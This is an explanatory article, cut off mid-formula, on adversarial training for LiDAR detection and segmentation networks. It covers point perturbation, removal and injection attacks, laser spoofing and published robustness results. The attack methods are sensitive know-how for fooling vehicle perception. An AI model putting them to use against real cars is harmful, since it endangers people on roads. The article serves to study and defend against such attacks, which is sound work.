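# Adversarial training for LiDAR perception: its need for labels, its computing cost and its limits against new attacks

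## What is adversarial training, and what attacks does a LiDAR model face?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input to try to make the model err, and the model learns from the altered input paired with the correct answer. Researchers first developed the method for images and later applied it to LiDAR, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars use to measure the shape of their surroundings.

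An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The worrying cases are those where the points of a pedestrian move by a few centimetres and the shape stays recognisable, but the model fails to detect the pedestrian. A scan with every pedestrian removed, by contrast, would mislead any human as well as any model.

### The scan and the networks that process it

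A LiDAR sensor sends out pulses of infrared light at many angles and records the echoes. Each echo becomes one point with three coordinates and sometimes an extra value, such as the intensity of the reflection (Kim and Kaur, 2024, *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*). The points from one full turn of a rotating sensor make up a scan and form a point cloud, $P = \{p_1, \dots, p_N\}$, with each $p_i$ in $\mathbb{R}^3$. In *SemanticKITTI*, Behley, Garbade and colleagues (2019) counted about 4.5 billion points in 43,552 scans, or roughly 104,000 per scan.

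Unlike pixels, these points have no grid and no fixed order. They also become sparser with distance, so a distant cyclist may appear as only a handful of points. If a surface absorbs a pulse or is out of range, the scan has no point for it, just as it has none for empty air.

Models perform two main tasks with such a scan. In object detection, the model outputs a list of 3D boxes, each with a position, size, heading, class such as car or pedestrian, and confidence score. In semantic segmentation, it outputs a class for each point, such as road, building, vegetation or person. The correct answer for segmentation therefore has as many entries as the scan has points, compared with a short list of boxes for detection.

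Before a network can do either job, it has to arrange the points somehow. Four arrangements are common:

- Point networks take the raw list. PointNet, the pioneer, passes each point through the same small network and then keeps the maximum of each feature over all points, so that the order of the list has no effect.
- Voxel networks divide space into small boxes and compute one set of features per occupied box, often by averaging the points inside it. The detector SECOND works this way.
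- Pillar networks use vertical columns in place of boxes. This turns the scene into something like an image viewed from above, which cheaper 2D convolutions can process. PointPillars is the usual example.
- Range-view networks project the scan onto an image in which each row is a laser beam, each column a horizontal angle, and each pixel a distance. Many segmentation models do this for speed. A typical image of 64 by 1,024 pixels has fewer pixels than a scan has points, so some detail goes missing.

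Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, point out that averaging the points in each voxel gives them all the same gradient, so a gradient-based attack pushes them all in the same direction. If a point crosses into the next voxel, the network's input changes abruptly, in a way the gradient does not reflect.

### The objective, and one step of training

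Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into a single formula. Their experiments were on small images, but the formula carries over. For a training set of $n$ labelled examples it becomes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_j\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_j+\delta_j,\, y_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th input (a scan) and $y_j$ is its correct label (the boxes, or the class of each point). The sum divided by $n$ is an average over the training set, which we use in place of the average over every scan the network might receive. $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and $L$ is the loss, a number that increases as the output gets further from the label. $\delta_j$ is a change to the $j$-th input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. When discussing a single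 example, we can drop the index $j$.

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed alteration can cause, and to reach the outer minimum, training adjusts the weights to keep that loss low. Ordinary training is the same with $\delta$ fixed at zero. If the loss stays small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack can fool the network on that input, but the formula gives no guarantee for alterations outside $\mathcal{S}$.

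Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so a search has to stand in for it. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For images, Mądry and colleagues write one PGD step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $t$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each component, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed input. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one such step and stops. On point clouds, Zhang, Hou and Yuan divide the gradient by its length where the image version takes signs, and they do the projection point by point: any point that has strayed more than the permitted distance from its original place goes back to that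 distance, along the same line.

One step of adversarial training on LiDAR data then runs as follows.

1. Take a labelled scan from the training set (in practice, a small batch of them).
2. Run the inner attack. With the weights held fixed, start from the scan or from a slightly randomised copy, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the coordinates, move the points uphill, return them to the permitted range, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
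3. Pass the altered scan through the network and compute the loss against the original label. The label stays as it was, since a car whose points have each moved by 5 cm is still the same car in the same place.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and update them as in ordinary training.

The attack then starts afresh on the next scan, because the weights have changed and yesterday's adversarial example may no longer work.

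Step 4 needs justification because the attack in step 2 depends on the weights, and the update ignores this dependence. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input still points the right way for the whole min-max problem. Mądry and colleagues admit that real networks break the theorem's assumptions, because they contain non-smooth parts and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. They justified the method empirically, by showing that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

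They also tested how closely PGD approximates the worst-case attack. They started the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. The conjecture needs separate evidence for LiDAR, because the tests used images and sorting points into voxels introduces discontinuities that pixels don't have.

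Papers that report "adversarial training" can differ considerably in method, starting with the number of rounds in step 2. Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 rounds on handwritten digits and 7 on small photographs. Zhang, Hou and Yuan trained LiDAR detectors with only one round for efficiency, although the attacks in their robustness tests used 40. They also add adversarial examples to the ordinary training scans, whereas the formula above replaces every scan with its altered version.

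### Digital attacks

A digital attack edits the recorded point cloud before the network processes it. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for stress-testing LiDAR models, describes the main digital attacks in a common notation. Each attack has a budget, the largest alteration the attacker may make. A budget measured as a distance is usually written $\epsilon$.

Point perturbation moves existing points:

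$$P_{\mathrm{adv}} = \{p_i + \delta_i\}_{i=1}^{N}, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

Zhang, Hou and Yuan tried limits from 0.5 to 10 cm on how far each point could move. The formula doesn't require a moved point to stay on the laser beam that measured it, so the result can be a scan that no real sensor would record.

Point removal deletes points (some papers call it detachment):

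$$P_{\mathrm{adv}} = P \setminus R, \qquad |R| \le \rho N$$

$R$ is the set of deleted points and $\rho$ is the share the attacker may delete. The attacker gives each point a saliency score $s_i = \|\partial L/\partial p_i\|_2$, which measures how strongly the loss changes when that point moves, and deletes the points with the highest scores. Zhang, Hou and Yuan delete points over ten rounds and recalculate the scores from the remaining points each time, because points depend on one another. They let the attacker delete at most 2% of the scan, or about 2,000 of 104,000 points.

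Point injection (also called attachment) adds $K$ new points:

$$P_{\mathrm{adv}} = P \cup Z, \qquad Z = \{z_1, \dots, z_K\}$$

In an injection attack, the attacker places new points where the most salient real points are, then shifts them by gradient steps without moving the real ones. A penalty based on the Chamfer distance keeps the new cloud close to the old. This distance is the average distance from each point of the first cloud to the nearest point of the second, plus the same average from the second cloud to the first. Zhang, Hou and Yuan injected 164 points in one dataset and 500 in another; Gkillas and colleagues injected 300. The $x+\delta$ of the min-max formula doesn't apply literally to removal and injection, because the altered scan no longer has $N$ points.

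Range-view networks need to be tested with their own attack, in which the attacker adds a perturbation $\Delta$ of limited size to the pixels of the range image $Y$, giving $Y_{\mathrm{adv}} = Y + \Delta$. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, compared this with moving the 3D points first and projecting them afterwards. The 3D attack lowered the overlap between predicted and true labels from 0.527 to 0.444, and the direct attack lowered it to 0.365. Projection rounds away part of the 3D perturbation, so a range-view model that withstands a 3D attack may still be vulnerable to a direct one.

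Zhang, Hou and Yuan argue that such edits are plausible even without an attacker, because sensors make range errors, dark surfaces absorb pulses, and the LiDARs of neighbouring cars interfere with each other. This reasonably defends the kind of change but not its targeting, since natural effects such as fog do not selectively alter the 2% of points with the largest gradients.

### Physical attacks

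A physical attack changes what the sensor records, so the attacker needs no access to the car's computer. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) say that LiDAR is exposed to spoofing because it is an active sensor. It sends out light and relies on what comes back.

In spoofing, someone near the road aims laser signals at the sensor so that it records false returns or loses true ones. This resembles digitally injecting or removing points, but the attacker faces different constraints. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse et al., 2026), a benchmark that simulates spoofing on real driving sequences, replays recorded vehicles as phantoms and models each laser ray separately. A phantom point hides whatever is behind it on the same ray, and a phantom placed behind a real surface never appears. The benchmark's removal attack deletes almost all the points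 in whole sectors of the view, whereas a digital attacker with a 2% budget picks individual points anywhere in the scan.

The other physical attack uses adversarial objects. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu and colleagues optimised the shape of an object on a vehicle's roof to mislead the detector. Zhang, Hou and Yuan attribute the attack's success to the rarity of such objects in training data.

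### How researchers measure the damage

For detectors the basic measure is mean average precision, mAP. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box by enough, average precision summarises the trade-off between false boxes and missed objects for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. Because detectors start from different levels, robustness studies often report a ratio:

$$\text{mAP ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{mAP}_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\mathrm{mAP}_{\mathrm{clean}}} \times 100\%$$

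A high ratio means that the attack did little, not that the detector is good, since a poor detector that stays equally poor under attack scores 100%. This matters for adversarial training, which can lower the denominator, the detector's performance without an attack. The ratio can also exceed 100%. Zhang, Hou and Yuan measured 103.19% for SECOND under one 7 cm perturbation attack, probably because sorting the moved points into new voxels disrupted the attacker's pattern.

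For segmentation the measure is mIoU, the mean overlap between predicted and true labels over $C$ classes:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{|A_c \cap B_c|}{|A_c \cup B_c|}, \qquad \mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU}_1 + \dots + \mathrm{IoU}_C}{C}$$

$A_c$ is the set of points that the model assigns to class $c$, and $B_c$ is the set of points that actually belong to it. The fraction is the number of points in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so points wrongly added to the class and points wrongly left out both lower the score. Rare classes such as motorcyclists count as much as common ones such as the road.

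Attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, but papers define success differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. In *ATLAS*, an injection succeeds if the detector draws a box that overlaps the phantom by at least 0.7 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), and a removal succeeds if no box overlaps the hidden vehicle by that much. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) exclude objects that the detector had already missed on the clean scan, because counting them would credit the attack with the detector's ordinary failures. They also count a correct detection as a success for the attacker if its confidence falls below 0.15.

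Results can also conflict for reasons other than the metric. In the *LiDAR-SHIELD* tests, a 10 cm perturbation left PointPillars with a mAP ratio of 10.59% and the voxel-based SECOND with 65.48%. Chandorkar and colleagues found the reverse order. Their perturbation attack reduced average precision on cars by 10.0% for PointPillars and 65.5% for the voxel-based CenterPoint. The datasets, the voxel detectors and the quantity that the attacker optimised all differed. A claim that either voxel or pillar networks are more robust therefore means little unless the attack is specified.

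Four datasets carry most of the experiments discussed below:

- KITTI has 7,481 training and 7,518 test scans from a single 64-beam sensor, with boxes for objects in the camera's field of view.
- The Waymo Open Dataset is much larger, with 158,361 training scans from several LiDARs and boxes all around the car.
- SemanticKITTI adds a class label for every point to 23,201 training and 20,351 test scans from KITTI's driving sequences.
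- SemanticPOSS, as *Meta-RangeSeg* (2022) describes it, has 2,988 sparser scans of a campus with many moving objects.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. PGD and the saliency-based attacks are white-box. A black-box attacker has no gradients and must either query the model and watch its outputs, or build adversarial examples on another model and hope they also fool the target. Spoofing is usually black-box. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found that flipping, rotating or rescaling the scan before detection helps little against an attacker who knows about it.

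White-box results show the worst case only if the attack searches well, though researchers often treat them as the worst case because the attacker knows more about the model. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas and colleagues report that PGD, a white-box attack, lowered the segmentation network LENet's mIoU on SemanticKITTI from 64.7 to 38.3. Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square patches, lowered it to 19.5 with the same nominal budget. A white-box attacker could have used the same patches, so the PGD result is far from the worst case and overstates the network's robustness.

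### Three claims about its limits

Critics of adversarial training make three claims about it, and the min-max formula gives each of them some initial plausibility.

Adversarial training needs labels because the correct answer $y$ is part of the loss that the inner attack raises and the weight update lowers. An unlabelled scan therefore seems to be of no use in either step.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Each round of the inner attack requires another forward and backward pass through the network, for every scan, throughout training. Tu and colleagues call the method infeasible when the adversary itself takes a lot of computation to train. Gkillas and colleagues, arguing for a rival defence in 2025, say that retraining requires substantial resources.

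The last claim is that protection transfers poorly to attacks absent from training, a criticism Gkillas and colleagues also make. Developers have to define $\mathcal{S}$ before training. If it contains only shifts of up to 5 cm per point, training does not directly teach the network to handle the loss of 2% of the points or the appearance of a phantom car. Some protection might still carry over, but only experiments can show how much.

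## How much robustness does adversarial training buy, and what does it take from ordinary accuracy?

The labels and computation that adversarial training needs are justified only if it adds a lot of robustness. For detectors, the main figures come from Zhang and colleagues' study of eight LiDAR detectors, posted in 2022 and published in a journal in 2024, which also supplied many of the attack settings described above. The evidence for segmentation is weaker. It comes from a 2022 method that its inventors tested only on their own kind of alteration, and a 2025 comparison by a team promoting a different defence.

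### Detectors trained against moved points

Zhang and colleagues trained detectors to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in KITTI, using 3,712 labelled scans for training and 3,769 for validation. For each detector, they trained a separate model against each kind of attack (perturbation, removal and injection). The main comparison tests each model on the kind of attack it was trained against, so the figures are generous in that respect.

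The perturbation test is also demanding because its 40-round PGD attack could move each point by up to 10 cm, while the one-round inner attack used during training allowed only 5 cm. The table gives mAP, on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after adversarial training.

| Detector | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
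|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 | 65.62 | 49.30 | 84.99 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 | 73.19 | 59.67 | 69.71 |
| PDV | 75.91 | 71.65 | 46.77 | 87.61 |
| PointPillars | 67.22 | 64.69 | 4.90 | 47.16 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 | 72.68 | 56.22 | 83.29 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 | 73.31 | 35.37 | 60.53 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 | 69.90 | 13.63 | 34.67 |
| PointRCNN | 72.62 | 70.94 | 10.49 | 38.36 |

Adversarial training raised every detector's score under attack, by between 10 points (Voxel-RCNN) and 42 (PointPillars). PointPillars went from finding almost nothing to a score of 47.16, still about 20 points below its score on clean scans with ordinary training. PointRCNN and 3DSSD, the two networks that work on raw points, stayed below 40.

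SECOND, PDV and Part-A² score higher under attack than on clean scans. An effective attack should lower scores, so these three detectors' gains are hard to trust. The other five detectors averaged 71.3 on clean scans with ordinary training. Under attack, they averaged 24.8 before adversarial training and 50.1 after it, so the defence recovered a little over half of the loss.

The gain can also be expressed as a distance, because Zhang and colleagues measured the undefended detectors at several attack budgets. Undefended PointRCNN scores 39.88 when points move by up to 5 cm, and the adversarially trained version scores about the same, 38.36, at 10 cm. Interpolating between the measured budgets gives a similar result for 3DSSD, PV-RCNN and Voxel-RCNN, where the trained model at 10 cm performs like the undefended one at between 5 and 6 cm. After adversarial training, an attacker must therefore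 move points nearly twice as far to do the same damage to these four detectors. For PointPillars the matching distance is a little under 2 cm, so the attacker must move points more than five times as far.

PointPillars was unusually vulnerable to begin with, though. For every point in a pillar, its network receives the point's coordinates and intensity, along with its distances from the pillar's centre and from the average position of the pillar's points. When Zhang and colleagues removed these two distances and trained the detector in the ordinary way, its mAP ratio under the 10 cm attack rose from 7.28% to 64.25%. The adversarially trained PointPillars keeps about 73% of its clean score under the same attack, so changing the input features gave most of the robustness that adversarial training did. They report only the ratio for the altered detector, so its clean accuracy may have dropped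 too.

### The price on clean scans

After training against perturbation, seven of the eight detectors lost between 1.2 and 4.3 points of accuracy on clean scans, and the eighth, PV-RCNN, gained 2.3 points. On average, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, which is small compared with the gains under attack.

Some loss of ordinary accuracy is expected. If every point may be 5 cm out of place, the network has to rely less on detail at that scale, even though that detail is real information in a clean scan. Chandorkar and colleagues similarly attribute the fragility of accurate detectors to their reliance on fine local geometry for their best scores, since perturbation attacks corrupt that geometry. The PointPillars experiment fits this account because the distances that made the detector vulnerable describe local geometry.

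However, adversarial training helps only when someone attacks, and it lowers accuracy the rest of the time. PointPillars, for example, loses 2.5 points on clean scans and gains 42.3 on attacked ones. Its average score across all scans therefore rises only if an attacker alters more than about one scan in 18, and attacks that common are hard to imagine on a public road. This average understates the benefit of adversarial training because it counts all scans equally. An attacker can choose the moment when a missed pedestrian does most harm, and slightly better boxes during the rest of the journey don't make up for that.

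Zhang and colleagues report one result per model and don't show how much results vary across repeated training runs. Gains of 20 or 40 points are far too large to be chance, but differences of about a point might be, and many of the clean-scan differences are that small.

### Removed and injected points

The other two attacks give much weaker results. The next table shows four of the eight detectors, chosen to include the largest gains and losses from conventional adversarial training.

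| Attack and detector | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: PDV | 75.91 | 75.23 | 36.54 | 58.14 |
| Removal: PointPillars | 67.22 | 67.17 | 43.79 | 45.86 |
| Removal: 3DSSD | 71.48 | 71.47 | 41.28 | 40.08 |
| Removal: PointRCNN | 72.62 | 72.27 | 49.74 | 52.69 |
| Injection: PDV | 75.91 | 74.25 | 58.49 | 76.48 |
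| Injection: PointPillars | 67.22 | 65.74 | 55.39 | 58.99 |
| Injection: 3DSSD | 71.48 | 36.00 | 59.23 | 35.96 |
| Injection: PointRCNN | 72.62 | 36.93 | 56.80 | 30.35 |

The removal attack deletes 2% of the LiDAR points in both training and testing. The eight detectors gained 6.2 points on average, but PDV's large gain raised that average. Half the detectors gained less than 3 points, and 3DSSD became slightly worse. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

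PDV had more to gain than the others because it sets its confidence using a count of the LiDAR points inside each candidate box. An attacker who deletes points interferes with that step directly. Adversarial training seems to have made PDV rely less on the count.

For most of the others, the deleted points probably carried information that training cannot replace. Zhang and colleagues note that a detector has to estimate seven numbers for each box (three for position, three for size and one for heading), and that this gets harder with fewer points. Their transfer tests also suggest that the lost information matters. SECOND kept 62.06% of its mAP when they chose the points to delete using PointPillars' gradients, and 67.92% when they used SECOND's own. An attack that does as much damage with another network's gradients is exploiting something in the scene, which retraining one network can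 only partly counter.

During training, the 164 injected points could shift by up to 5 cm from where they started. Zhang and colleagues don't state the test limit beside the results, but the undefended scores for all eight detectors match those their appendix lists for shifts of up to 1 m. The test limit was therefore probably 1 m, 20 times the training limit. The attack is still mild, because points that move far end up away from the places where they do most damage. Undefended 3DSSD scores 59.23 at 1 m and only 45.29 at 10 cm. A sensible attacker allowed 1 m would use the smaller shift, so the injection results probably overstate the detectors' robustness, with or without the defence.

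Adversarial training raised the scores of six detectors by 2 to 18 points under this attack, but the scores of 3DSSD and PointRCNN fell sharply. The training hurt PointRCNN more than the attack did. The adversarially trained version scores 36.93 on clean scans, while the ordinary version scores 56.80 under attack.

Zhang and colleagues report the collapse without explaining it. It is probably related to architecture, since 3DSSD and PointRCNN are the only two purely point-based networks of the eight. A voxel network can average an injected point with its real neighbours, while a point network takes it in as a separate point, so training on scans with false points at the most sensitive spots may disturb a point network more. This explanation is a guess, and two detectors are too few to settle it.

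### Balancing the two losses

Zhang and colleagues propose balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT) to reduce the drop in clean accuracy. In each training step, the detector processes a clean scan and an altered one. Simply adding the two losses can let one dominate, so BAFT reweights them at each step. The idea comes from focal loss, an image-detection method that gives hard examples more influence than easy ones.

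The weights come about as follows.

1. Compute the loss on the clean scan, $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$, and on the adversarial scan, $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$.

2. Turn them into two shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{\mathrm{clean}} = \frac{e^{-L_{\mathrm{clean}}}}{e^{-L_{\mathrm{clean}}}+e^{-L_{\mathrm{adv}}}}, \qquad p_{\mathrm{adv}} = 1-p_{\mathrm{clean}}$$

The scan with the smaller loss gets the larger share, so a large $p$ means that the detector currently finds this version easy.

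3. Give each version a raw weight that is high when its share is low:

$$\tilde{w} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p + \zeta$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma = 2$ and $\zeta = 0.5$.

4. Divide each raw weight by the sum of the two, which gives $w_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{adv}}$.

5. Train on the weighted sum:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = w_{\mathrm{clean}}L_{\mathrm{clean}} + w_{\mathrm{adv}}L_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

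Suppose the clean loss is 1 and the adversarial loss is 2. The clean and altered scans then have shares of 0.73 and 0.27, raw weights of 0.52 and 1.20, and final weights of 0.30 and 0.70, so the altered scan has more than twice the influence of the clean one. Without $\zeta$, the clean scan's weight would drop to about 0.03, and the detector would learn almost nothing from it in that step. If the two losses are equal, the weights are equal too, and if the clean scan becomes the harder one, it gets the larger weight.

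The next table compares ordinary training, conventional adversarial training (AT) and BAFT, with scores averaged over the eight detectors.

| Attack | Clean: ordinary | Clean: AT | Clean: BAFT | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: AT | Attacked: BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 72.1 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 34.5 | 63.3 | 61.7 |
| Removal | 72.1 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 45.0 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| Injection | 72.1 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 61.4 | 60.3 | 65.0 |

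For perturbation attacks, BAFT recovers the lost clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under attack by about 1.6 points. It beats conventional adversarial training on clean scans for all eight detectors, though five of them remain slightly below ordinary training. For removal attacks, BAFT raises clean accuracy above ordinary training for every detector, by 2.2 points on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using it as data augmentation, and they also report gains on scans with simulated snow and sensor faults.

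The averages for the injection attack hide poor results for PointRCNN and 3DSSD, which BAFT only partly corrects. BAFT raises PointRCNN's score from 36.93 to 63.14 on clean scans and from 30.35 to 54.54 under attack, but ordinary training gives 72.62 and 56.80. 3DSSD shows the same pattern. Both detectors do better without the defence, both on clean scans and under this attack.

One experiment on PDV separates the effect of the weights from the effect of including clean scans at all. Adding the two losses without weights gave 73.59 on clean scans and 72.48 under perturbation. BAFT, which weights the losses, gave 74.34 and 76.61, so the weights help. Conventional adversarial training gave 71.65 and 87.61. That last score is one of the suspicious ones, but on these figures robustness falls as clean scans gain influence over training.

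Image research has found a harsher version of this trade-off. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) re-tested several adversarially trained networks that label the pixels of photographs. Some of them performed almost exactly like ordinary networks on clean images and, like them, had no robustness. The percentage of adversarial samples in training mattered most, more than the choice of training method or network. BAFT's detectors do score far better under PGD than undefended ones, so this result doesn't show that BAFT fails. But it is a reason to be wary of a defence that doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data until it has been tested against strong attacks.

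### Segmentation: a method that trains on blurred scans

Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Improving the Anti-attack Capability of the RangeNet++*, set out to protect RangeNet++, a segmentation network that works on range images. They split the labelled part of SemanticKITTI into sequences 00–05 for training, 06 for validation and 07–10 for testing. Each pixel of their range image holds the distance, the three coordinates and the strength of the reflection.

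They made two changes. The first gives the network information about the shape of the surface around each pixel. A pixel and its neighbours above, below, left and right define four small planes, and the angles between those planes give the network six extra values. The second change, the one that resembles adversarial training, adds altered range images to the training set.

To alter an image, they compare each pixel $p_i$ with its eight neighbours $p_j$ and move it part of the way towards their average:

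$$p_i' = p_i + \alpha\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} p_j - p_i\right)$$

The strength $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$, each pixel becomes the average of its neighbours, so the "attack" is a blur that smears the edges between objects. It uses no gradients, labels or knowledge of the network. Zhou and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the same altered images can be used against any model. But it also means the method lacks the inner attack of the min-max formula, which would search for the alteration that most increases the network's loss.

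When Zhou and colleagues attacked plain RangeNet++ by blurring the test images with random strengths, its mIoU fell from 40.7 to 27.0. With the surface features added, it fell from 41.2 to 31.7, and when the network was also trained on blurred images, it fell only from 40.5 to 40.1. On clean scans, this last version scored 0.2 points lower than the plain network.

A network trained on blurred images should cope with blurred images, so this result is weak evidence of wider robustness, even with no apparent loss of ordinary accuracy. Scores for individual classes also changed more than the average. On clean scans, tree trunks fell from 37.8 to 32.0 and motorcycles from 34.5 to 30.6, while fences and terrain each rose by 2.6. For a car, the loss on motorcycles matters more than the gain on terrain.

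### The same defence against a gradient attack

Gkillas and colleagues run a harder test in their 2025 paper on purification. They use Zhou and colleagues' method as the adversarial retraining baseline for LENet, another range-view network, and attack it with PGD applied directly to the range image. They don't specify whether the retraining used blurred images or gradient-based ones, which matters for interpreting the result.

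On SemanticPOSS at a budget of 6, this is the attack that lowered LENet's mIoU from 0.527 to 0.365 (on a scale of 0 to 1). Retraining brings it back up to 0.431. The share of the loss that retraining recovers is

$$\frac{0.431-0.365}{0.527-0.365} = \frac{0.066}{0.162} \approx 41\%$$

The same calculation works for the other budgets and for SemanticKITTI, where the clean score is 0.647.

| Dataset | Budget | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, retrained | Share recovered |
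|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticPOSS | 3 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 40% |
| SemanticPOSS | 6 | 0.365 | 0.431 | 41% |
| SemanticPOSS | 9 | 0.344 | 0.432 | 48% |
| SemanticKITTI | 3 | 0.501 | 0.564 | 43% |
| SemanticKITTI | 6 | 0.469 | 0.557 | 49% |
| SemanticKITTI | 9 | 0.417 | 0.531 | 50% |

Retraining thus recovers between 40% and 50% of the lost overlap, compared with 96% by the same measure in Zhou and colleagues' test. The two papers use different networks and data, so the attack may not explain the whole gap, but a search that uses gradients is a much stronger attack than a blur. Gkillas and colleagues' purification method scores higher than retraining in every row, but they had little reason to tune the retraining baseline as carefully as their own method.

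The published figures include no clean score for the retrained LENet. The shares above compare the retrained network with the undefended network's clean score, so they don't show any accuracy lost to retraining on ordinary scans. If attacks lower the retrained network's score, as they should, its clean mIoU on SemanticPOSS must be at least 0.449, its score under the weakest attack. The loss from retraining is then at most 0.078 on SemanticPOSS and, by the same reasoning, at most 0.083 on SemanticKITTI. The figures are therefore consistent with anything from no loss to a substantial one.

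The recovery is also uneven across classes. On SemanticPOSS at budget 6, the attack lowered the IoU for cars from 0.787 to 0.417, and retraining raised it to 0.671, recovering more than two thirds of the loss. The IoU for people fell from 0.765 to 0.671 and recovered only to 0.698. Riders recovered less than a quarter of their loss, and traffic signs almost none. For bicycles and fences, the retrained network did worse under attack than the undefended one. Because mIoU weights all classes equally, a gain for stones raises it as much as an equal gain for people.

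Gkillas and colleagues then drove a test vehicle with a 16-beam LiDAR through a city for 20 minutes. LENet had been trained on SemanticKITTI, which uses a 64-beam sensor, and was given no labelled scans from the new sensor. At a budget of 2, retraining raised the score under attack from 0.361 to 0.384. At a budget of 3, the only setting shared by all three tests, the gain was 0.032 on the vehicle, compared with 0.051 on SemanticPOSS and 0.063 on SemanticKITTI.

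The vehicle's drive produced no true labels, so Gkillas and colleagues used the undefended network's output on clean scans as the correct answer. The undefended network therefore has an mIoU of 1 on clean scans, and retraining recovered less than 4% of the mIoU lost at budget 2. But this method counts any disagreement with the undefended network as a mistake, even where the retrained network is right and the undefended one is wrong, so the true benefit could be larger than measured.

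### Whether the figures carry over to newer models

Zhang and colleagues compared designs from 2018 to 2022, and their results for undefended models have held up. In *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), Gkillas and colleagues found that PointPillars kept 33.02% of its mAP under a 5 cm perturbation on KITTI, compared with 32.86% in Zhang and colleagues' figures. For SECOND, the two values are 90.91% and 91.94%. On SemanticKITTI at budget 6, LENet loses 17.8 points of mIoU, about as much as two other range-view networks, CENet (17.4) and FIDNet (16.7). None of the models in these tests had gone through adversarial training, so the tests confirm how vulnerable undefended models are but not how much adversarial training helps.

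*Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes a training framework for LiDAR segmentation that uses a synthetic set of contaminated scans. The framework is meant for cases where an attacker has tampered with the labelled data that a model learns from before moving to a new setting. Its results therefore don't show how well adversarial training works against altered scans on the road.

Newer detectors have room to become more robust. Chandorkar and colleagues tested FocalFormer3D, a detector with a transformer head, on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with a 32-beam sensor. Its clean mAP is 70.5, compared with 35.9 for PointPillars. Under their perturbation attack, its average precision on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists fell by 81.5%, compared with 23.9% for PointPillars and 38.9% for PillarNeSt, a recent pillar-based detector with a clean mAP of 66.9. The researchers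 recommend training future detectors on adversarially altered scans. This may lower FocalFormer3D's accuracy on clean scans by more than the 1 to 4 points that most of the older detectors lost, if that accuracy depends on the fine geometry that adversarial training makes a network rely on less.

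## Why does adversarial training need labelled scans?

Every detector in the comparisons above learned from scans in which people had marked the objects. Adversarial training uses these labels twice in each step. It may also need more of them than ordinary training, because training a robust model seems to take more examples.

A team can reuse the labels it made for ordinary training, so adversarial training adds to the labelling cost only when it requires more examples. The team has to pay for new labels if it has too few scans, or if it moves to a sensor or city that those scans don't cover.

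### Where the label enters the objective

For a single labelled scan, the min-max formula comes down to two lines:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{*},\, y)$$

The top line is the inner attack and the bottom line is the weight update, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The label $y$ appears in both.

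In the inner attack, the label defines what counts as damage. Zhang and colleagues write their attack on a detector as the search for an altered scan that minimises

$$J = -L_{\mathrm{det}}(P_{\mathrm{adv}}, G) + \lambda\, D(P, P_{\mathrm{adv}})$$

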